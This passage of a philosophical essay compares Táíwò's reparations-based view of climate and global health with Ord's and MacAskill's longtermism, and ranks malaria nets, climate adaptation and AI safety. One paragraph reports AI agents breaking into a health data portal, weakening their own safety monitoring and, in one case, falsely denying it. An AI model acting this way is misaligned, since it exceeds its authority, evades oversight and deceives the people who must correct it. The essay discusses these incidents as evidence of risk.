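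Táíwò, working with Anna Saez and Chun Hin Tsoi, looked for the same pattern between countries by statistically comparing former colonies with former colonisers (pages 215 to 222 of the book). They examined how climate vulnerability, meaning how exposed a population is to climate harm and how little it can do to cope, follows colonial history. Sojourners' *A Constructive View of Reparations* lists the measures as life expectancy, maternal mortality, adequacy of diet, literacy, sanitation and the effectiveness of government, which covers civil liberties, political rights and accountability. The most vulnerable states were former colonies, and the least vulnerable were former colonisers. Grist reports that the vast majority of former colonial powers have average incomes well over twice those of many of their former colonies, and that the other measures follow similar patterns.

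These measures reflect a country's ability to cope more than its exposure. A literacy rate, for instance, does not predict the height of a storm surge. A comparison of averages also cannot show how vulnerable a country would have been if nobody had colonised it, and Táíwò cannot easily supply that comparison, since he rejected harm repair for needing one. The United States and Australia were colonies too, and they are now rich and relatively well protected. He can explain this by saying that European settlers there took the advantages for themselves, but then the history of who dispossessed whom explains more than whether a country was a colony.

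Using a different method, Osorio (2025), in *To What Extent Does Being Colonised Influence Climate Vulnerability?*, also found that colonised countries were more vulnerable than countries that were never colonised. The study combined the University of Notre Dame's index of countries' climate vulnerability and readiness with a University of Zurich dataset on colonial rule. However, the length of colonisation, the period of independence and the intensity of political domination had no significant relationship with vulnerability. If colonial rule itself caused the vulnerability, one would expect longer or more intense rule to cause more of it. Táíwò could reply that vulnerability depends on a country's place in a world system, which a short occupation can fix as firmly as a long one. This reply is plausible, but it makes his causal claim harder to test.

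The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has accepted part of the claim. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Case for Climate Reparations* (2023) reports that the panel's latest assessment attributed differences in vulnerability to historic inequities, including colonialism. But the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that vulnerability alone would justify giving vulnerable countries priority. The history is needed to explain why some countries should pay more than others, so doubts about the statistics do not weaken the case for protecting vulnerable people.

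### Targets, tactics and their critics

Táíwò separates targets, the places we should hope to reach, from tactics, which people can join or start now. He names four targets:

- unconditional cash transfers, including payments over time to Black Americans descended from enslaved people;
- much larger payments by rich countries into international funds such as the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in poorer countries;
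- an end to tax havens, so that governments can tax hidden wealth and spend it on the first two;
- community control over resources for Black, Indigenous and other colonised peoples. Georgetown University's article on the book gives the example of moving utilities from investors to communities.

Táíwò's main tactic is to campaign for institutions to take money out of fossil fuels, prisons and racist policing and invest it in Black and Indigenous communities. He also wants residents to work with researchers and lawyers to gather evidence of environmental harm, unions to bargain for their communities as well as their members, and local groups to make decisions together across borders. In her review for Bookforum, Natasha Lennard admired the argument but thought these solutions might read like "a grab bag of activist wishes".

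Battistoni, in *What Will Worldmaking Require?*, points out that nearly all the proposals would help people live with a hotter climate, but few would directly reduce the emissions that heat it. She cites the legal scholar Maxine Burkett, who argues that a reparative scheme must limit the perpetrator's ability to repeat the offence. Paying for sea walls while continuing to burn coal would fail that test. As Battistoni says, the constructive view doesn't rule out emissions cuts, but they can conflict with Táíwò's aim of letting communities determine their own future, because some may decide that fossil fuels are their best protection. India, for example, has been building coal plants partly to power air conditioning during heatwaves.

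Táíwò wants emissions to fall. Grist's profile describes rapid decarbonisation as his most immediate priority, and he has proposed a publicly owned authority to remove carbon dioxide from the air. He also has a practical answer to part of the conflict. He told Jones that South Sudan, Nigeria and Angola get more than 40 per cent of government revenue from oil and gas, and asked why they should join a transition led by the countries that gained most from the old energy system. Reparations might persuade them to cooperate. This does not settle what to do if a community takes the money and still chooses coal. Táíwò could say that self-determination gives nobody a right to impose dangerous warming on others, including people born later, but he would then have to accept limits on what formerly colonised countries may decide for themselves.

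Battistoni also finds the targets too modest for worldmaking. The New International Economic Order, which Táíwò admires, aimed to change the terms on which poor countries sold their commodities, whereas closing tax havens and filling a climate fund would leave most of the world economy as it is. The later *Debt justice for climate reparations* (Táíwò and Bigger 2022) goes further, setting out how the United States and other rich countries could restructure or cancel poor countries' debts as a first step. That would free money for public spending, but the countries would soon be borrowing again under much the same rules unless those changed too. Battistoni's historical warning is harder to answer. The original movement split after the 1973 oil embargo because some members sold oil and others had to buy it, and a new alliance would have the same division.

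The Notre Dame reviewer doubts Táíwò's political strategy. Táíwò writes that political systems are most open to progressive change when the interests of elites align with those of the people the system harms, and the reviewer thinks the four targets are designed for a compromise between these groups. The reviewer objects that elites are less likely to agree to more radical changes, and would rather build a mass movement against the fossil fuel industry. That would mean stressing the jobs and other benefits of renewable energy at home, whereas Táíwò presents payments abroad as an easier way for rich countries to meet their climate goals.

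Táíwò is closer to the reviewer in his interviews than in the book. In 2022 he said of justice's opponents that "for justice to win, those people have to lose", and that no clever framing would produce a consensus. In 2025 he told Stephenson that a few legislators' aides were never going to negotiate a change this large, and called for mass organisation of the kind labour unions have achieved. One can read the targets as concessions a movement might win from reluctant elites along the way. That reading is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a movement strong enough to close the tax havens would go on to replace the system that created them.

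### Ord and MacAskill on climate change

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in a thousand. He meant this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that could easily be three times too high or too low. He thought even very severe warming would probably leave large parts of the world habitable, and he found no known mechanism likely to end humanity, so most of his estimate reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he judged that the risk had fallen, because the highest emissions paths looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given rise in carbon dioxide.

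If the catastrophe killed everyone, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would amount to 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, before counting future generations. Ord also treats climate change as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, for example by straining relations between great powers. But he rates engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence as far more dangerous.

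MacAskill also doubts that warming would end civilisation by itself, but he strongly supports decarbonisation. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and seas will keep rising for thousands of years, so cutting emissions is one of the clearest ways to affect the distant future. Clean energy also prevents deaths from air pollution now, and cheap power helps poor countries to grow. His least familiar reason is that if civilisation collapsed, the survivors might need easily accessible coal to industrialise again, so we should leave some in the ground. He uses clean energy innovation as a baseline for longtermists to compare other projects against, because it is good on so many different assumptions.

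Both discuss how the harm is distributed. MacAskill says that poor farming countries in the tropics would suffer most, though they emitted least, and that this is unjust. But the injustice is not a separate term in the expected-value calculation, and it does not determine how climate change ranks against other risks.

### A disaster in Haiti

Haiti shows the difference this makes. OpenGlobalRights' *Racial justice, climate justice, and reparations* links the country's climate vulnerability to the indemnity France extracted. Suppose that storms will kill 100,000 people there over the coming century (an invented figure), that a programme of shelters, drainage and tree planting would save them all, and that the storms pose no threat to human survival.

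On Táíwò's account, the storms would deprive Haitians of the capabilities that justice requires and undo some of what their revolution won, in a country that outsiders have impoverished for two centuries. The programme should therefore rank very high, and France and other beneficiaries of that history should pay much of the cost, regardless of how many people might live in the next million years.

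A longtermist would compare the programme with the donor's one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk from the previous section. If the future is long and safe, that cut is worth 80 million expected lives, far more than the 100,000 Haitians the programme would save. If the danger continues in later centuries, the cut is worth about 80,000 expected lives, slightly fewer than the programme would save. The programme's low ranking therefore depends on a long and safe future, and on a project that really does reduce the risk by that much.

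Longtermists could also give Haiti higher priority because of the political effects that worry Táíwò. If disasters in many poor countries led rich ones to build permanent systems of surveillance and detention, the damage might outlast the disasters by centuries. MacAskill has reason to take this seriously, since he worries about value lock-in. But the harm to Haitians would then count for more because of its effects on politics elsewhere, whereas for Táíwò it matters enough without those effects.

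Both accounts support making solar power and batteries cheaper. This would reduce warming and the small chance that it becomes extreme, and would give Haitians electricity without imported fuel. A longtermist might be content for a company in California to own the patents and the power stations, as long as emissions fell quickly. Táíwò would ask who controls the grid and who pays for it. The two accounts also differ on adaptation, because shelters in Haiti would protect people there but do almost nothing to reduce existential risk.

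### Legal duties and climate finance

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, described climate change as an "urgent and existential threat" in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Climate change can literally threaten the existence of a low-lying island state even if humanity survives. Ord would not call the loss of one country an existential catastrophe, but Táíwò has strong reason to treat it as a grave injustice.

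As Toussaint (2025) explains, the court affirmed that states may owe reparations if they fail to prevent climate harm, to act diligently or to cooperate in good faith. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant would still have to prove a breach and a sufficiently direct causal link to its losses. The court's standard is much closer to Page's idea of answering for wrongdoing than to Táíwò's idea of liability, which could apply to a country that broke no rule but grew rich on coal. Much of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted dates from before the first UN climate treaty in 1992, and it is uncertain how far the court's reasoning extends to those emissions. Toussaint adds that African campaigns over slavery and colonial crimes have rarely engaged with climate change. The Accra commitments of June 2026 did, however, ask for climate finance.

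Governments have been more willing to pay into funds than to admit a legal debt. At the 2022 UN climate summit in Egypt, they agreed to set up a loss and damage fund for vulnerable countries. Robinson, in *Development for Some, Disaster for Others*, called the fund a step in the right direction but "a pittance" compared with the damage. By late 2025, governments had pledged about $800 million. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated that Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, did $8.8 billion in physical damage there, eleven times the amount pledged for all vulnerable countries.

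Governments have made larger promises about climate finance in general. In 2024 they set a goal of 300 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. At the summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, they called for adaptation finance to at least triple by 2035. The loss and damage fund also invited its first applications there, for a total of 250 million dollars.

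Táíwò would consider not only the size of these sums but also whether they come as loans, how the projects they fund are governed, and who can propose those projects. He told Hu that money meant for the poor can end up protecting the investments of large asset managers, while people in the receiving countries pay fees to use the infrastructure.

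## Artificial intelligence, malaria and the ranking of risks

Táíwò raised similar questions about who controls money meant for the poor in his one direct comment on longtermism, which he wrote with the philosopher Joshua Stein. The Guardian published it in November 2022, soon after the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been the richest backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and statistics to decide how donors can do the most good. Ord and MacAskill founded it before they became known for longtermism.

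Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, compared the $80 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy spent on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence in 2021 with the $30 million it gave that year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets. Malaria had killed 627,000 people the year before. The choice of charity was pointed, because MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) had just called the Against Malaria Foundation the classic example of a cause the movement approves of.

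The article argues that rich donors have captured the movement's agenda and that the danger from AI is too speculative to outrank needs we know about. Either argument could be right without the other.

### What the foundation spent

The comparison is between a whole cause and a single charity. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021. It announced $300 million for programmes chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but had not yet allocated all of it. The grants included $27 million for nets in two Nigerian states, through a different charity from the one in the comparison, and $5 million to help Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduce a malaria vaccine. Open Philanthropy therefore promised nearly four times as much to global health as it spent on AI.

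Later events are more favourable to Táíwò and Stein's argument. When Berger (2021) announced the $300 million in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, the foundation tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. But its funding to GiveWell for 2023 to 2025 was $300 million in total. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, as Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. GiveWell's programmes accounted for up to three-quarters of the foundation's grants in 2021, but were at first due to receive only a little over a tenth of its giving in 2026, according to GiveWell.

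Then in July 2026 it raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell's malaria team expected to direct nearly three times as much money as in 2025. The increase is very good news for people at risk of malaria, but they had no more say in it than in the cuts.

The need has hardly changed since the article appeared. The World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion fighting it, while the target for 2025 was $9.3 billion.

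### Whether donors have captured the agenda

Táíwò and Stein describe philanthropy as a simple power structure in which the rich give and the poor receive. Effective altruism was supposed to restrain donors by discouraging wasteful spending. They argue that longtermism instead lets billionaires pass off pet projects as rigorous concern for humanity. This is easier when nobody can check the results. Surveys will show that children are still falling ill if a bed-net programme fails, but nobody can observe an extinction that a research grant prevented.

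Coefficient Giving (2025) partly concedes this, acknowledging that donors' preferences dominate philanthropy as a whole and that philanthropists get little feedback on whether their money worked. For goals such as reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, where the evidence is weakest, the foundation relies less on formal cost-effectiveness estimates for each grant and more on qualitative comparisons, which leaves donors the most discretion.

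The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) reports in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that FTX's Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. MacAskill also advised the fund until the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. These roles gave him a conflict of interest, even if the grants were worthwhile. Crary adds that tax exemptions for wealthy foundations deprive the public of money that voters could have decided how to spend.

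None of this shows that AI is safe. Smoke alarm companies have an interest in warning people about fires, but fires are still a real danger. A donor's motives give us reason to discount the donor's own opinion and look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain, but we can't infer from those motives what that evidence will show.

The argument that the AI grants are undemocratic applies equally to the malaria grants, because the same couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money for both. Táíwò and Stein mention "participatory funding", in which the people a charity affects would control the money. This is a reasonable remedy, but it would not necessarily move money from AI to mosquito nets, since people in Malawi might prefer to spend it on roads.

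### Whether the danger is too speculative

Táíwò and Stein write that we are uncertain about the effects of AI but know how many people malaria kills. Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to ignore a danger, and they don't treat it as a sufficient reason elsewhere, since they praise effective altruists for preparing for pandemics that may never come. They also say that fraud at a crypto company is far more likely than a "robot apocalypse". That is surely true, but fraud would do far less harm than a disaster that killed everyone, so we can't decide which deserves more effort by comparing their probabilities alone.

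They describe longtermists as worried about unlikely catastrophes in the far future. In *The Precipice*, however, Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for climate change. He put the chance from all causes together at one in six. These were one philosopher's judgements in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and he had no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

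By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that one agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably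 a model does what its developers intend.

These incidents do not show that an AI system could kill billions of people, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor. The case of the shelved model is partly reassuring, because the tests caught the problem and the company acted on the results. But agents that exceed their authority and weaken the controls on them are doing on a small scale what people who fear losing control of AI have warned about.

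Some specialists think the larger danger is close. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in November. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considers current models low-risk. These are informed guesses about the near future, and other specialists disagree sharply with them.

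Crary is more sceptical. In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026), she doubted that language models will become agents. Agency, as she understands it, involves stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. Perhaps no model does that, but the software that broke into the health portal could do so without being an agent in this sense. She is more persuasive when she argues that talk of "AI safety" can draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as loss of privacy, biased decisions, exploitation of workers and heavy energy use. Her larger claim, that longtermism gives AI companies moral cover, fits some of their leaders better than it fits the people who want the companies to stop. She mentions one such person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the United States to halt AI research.

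### Ranking the three by expected value

If AI could become dangerous within ten years, someone can take the danger seriously without accepting any longtermist premise. Malaria kills about one person in 13,000 each year. A yearly chance of one in 13,000 that AI kills everyone would mean as many expected deaths as malaria causes now. On Hubinger's estimate, expected deaths from AI over a decade would be at least 800 million among people already alive, compared with about six million from malaria at the present rate. This calculation does not depend on humanity lasting a million years, or on whether it is good to create happy people.

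Money may do little to solve a large problem, so a donor should not necessarily choose AI. Suppose a foundation has $100 million. Spending it on mosquito nets would save 20,000 people, and spending it on storm shelters and drainage would save 5,000. Spending it on AI safety would remove one ten-thousandth of whatever chance there is that AI kills everyone.

| Chance that AI kills everyone (invented figures) | Expected lives saved by AI safety, people now alive | Ranking, counting only people now alive | Expected lives saved by AI safety, 80 trillion future people |
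|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 80,000 | AI safety, nets, adaptation | 800 million |
| 1 per cent | 8,000 | Nets, AI safety, adaptation | 80 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 800 | Nets, adaptation, AI safety | 8 million |

AI safety ranks above nets once the chance of catastrophe reaches 2.5 per cent. The last column assumes a long and safe future, which puts AI safety first in every row, so longtermism changes the ranking only in the lower two rows. Anyone who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's, and thinks the money would do this much good, can choose AI safety for the sake of people already alive.

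The assumed one ten-thousandth reduction in risk matters as much as the probability, and we know much less about it. If the grant removed only one part in 100,000, AI safety would save 8,000 expected lives even at a 10 per cent risk, and nets would come first. Researchers have measured the effects of nets in trials, but nobody has measured how far a research grant lowers the chance of extinction, and some grants could raise it by helping companies build more capable systems. Táíwò and Stein's argument would have been stronger if they had doubted the effect of the spending more than the existence of the danger.

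The table also counts only deaths, while MacAskill's recent work covers many other things that could go wrong. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI systems can do research, the total research effort could grow far faster than the human workforce ever has. A century of technological progress might then take only a few years. Governments would have to decide very quickly about new weapons, ownership of resources in space and the moral status of digital minds, and some of those decisions would be hard to reverse. A small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would not prevent that, since the developers might be that group.

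### The constructive view's questions

The Guardian article does not mention slavery, colonialism or reparations. Its call for "proven, efficient solutions to imminent needs" is closer to early effective altruism than to Táíwò's book, in which he seeks changes that would make countries less dependent on donations. No later comment by him on AI is known, though one may exist. The constructive view still suggests four questions to ask about bed nets, climate adaptation and AI safety. The answers below are inferences from his account, not positions he has taken.

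Malaria's burden is more unequal than that of climate change or human extinction from AI. WHO places 95 per cent of malaria deaths in its African region, and most of those who die are children under five. Mosquitoes and climate explain some of this, but so does politics, since the global eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s largely left out sub-Saharan Africa. Climate change harms people in a similarly unequal pattern and makes malaria worse. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists it among the reasons for the shortfall, along with shrinking donor funding and biological resistance. Human extinction would be the most equally shared of the three harms, so ranking risks by how unequally they fall puts bed nets and climate adaptation ahead of AI safety.

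The case for acting on AI becomes much stronger when we consider who controls the decision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, decide whether to build systems that some of their own staff think could kill everyone. A market trader in Lagos has no say. Táíwò wants a world without domination, and exposure to a danger that others choose to create looks like domination even if the catastrophe never comes. The same concern applies, in a milder form, to funding for malaria nets. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its bar for funding a programme from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thought might lead to about $90 million in additional grants. That was probably a good decision, but an American charity made it on behalf of families in other countries.

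On Táíwò's view, liability for mosquito nets and climate adaptation would fall mainly on those who inherited the advantages of empire. The $5.4 billion gap between malaria spending and its target would then be part of what they owe rather than a request for charity. This reasoning isn't needed to decide who should fund AI safety, because the companies that create the danger are easy to identify and can afford to reduce it. Charging them would also free philanthropic money for other purposes.

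Bed nets do not lock in inherited advantage, though buying them every few years does not change the reasons why a country cannot pay for its own. AI could entrench inherited advantage very deeply. Suppose safety researchers succeed, and the most capable systems perfectly obey three companies in California. Ord would regard the catastrophe as averted, unless the world that followed were bad enough to count as a permanent dystopia. Táíwò could regard the same outcome as a continuation of global racial empire with better technology. The constructive view would therefore favour work on who owns and governs AI over work that only makes it obedient, and MacAskill's worry about small groups seizing power gives him reason to agree.

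Inherited advantage can also enter the calculation itself, as in an argument that Crary reports. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country might do more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying that he does not think their lives are worth more in themselves, and that public health should generally favour the worse off. On Táíwò's account, the original argument is also flawed because people in rich countries are more productive partly as a result of the history that made other countries poor, so saving them first would reward the advantage they inherited.

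Crary thinks the problem extends beyond one argument. She holds that nobody can recognise an injustice of this kind by adding up wellbeing from an impartial standpoint, because recognising it requires knowing the history of the institutions that produced it. This seems too strong, since a longtermist can learn the history and still add up wellbeing. But, as with climate change, the history would matter to the longtermist only through its effects on wellbeing.

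Longtermists have answered critics like Crary by saying that they advise people on where the next dollar would do the most good, not on how society should divide all its money. They can prefer to fund AI safety and still want governments to spend far more on malaria. This is a good answer to the charge that they do not care about people suffering now, but a weaker one to Táíwò and Stein's complaint about power, because at present the owner of the next dollar usually decides where it goes.

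The two causes have begun to overlap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for $10–30 million of research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially for people in low- and middle-income countries. Táíwò's questions would apply to this money too, including whether people in those countries help choose the projects.
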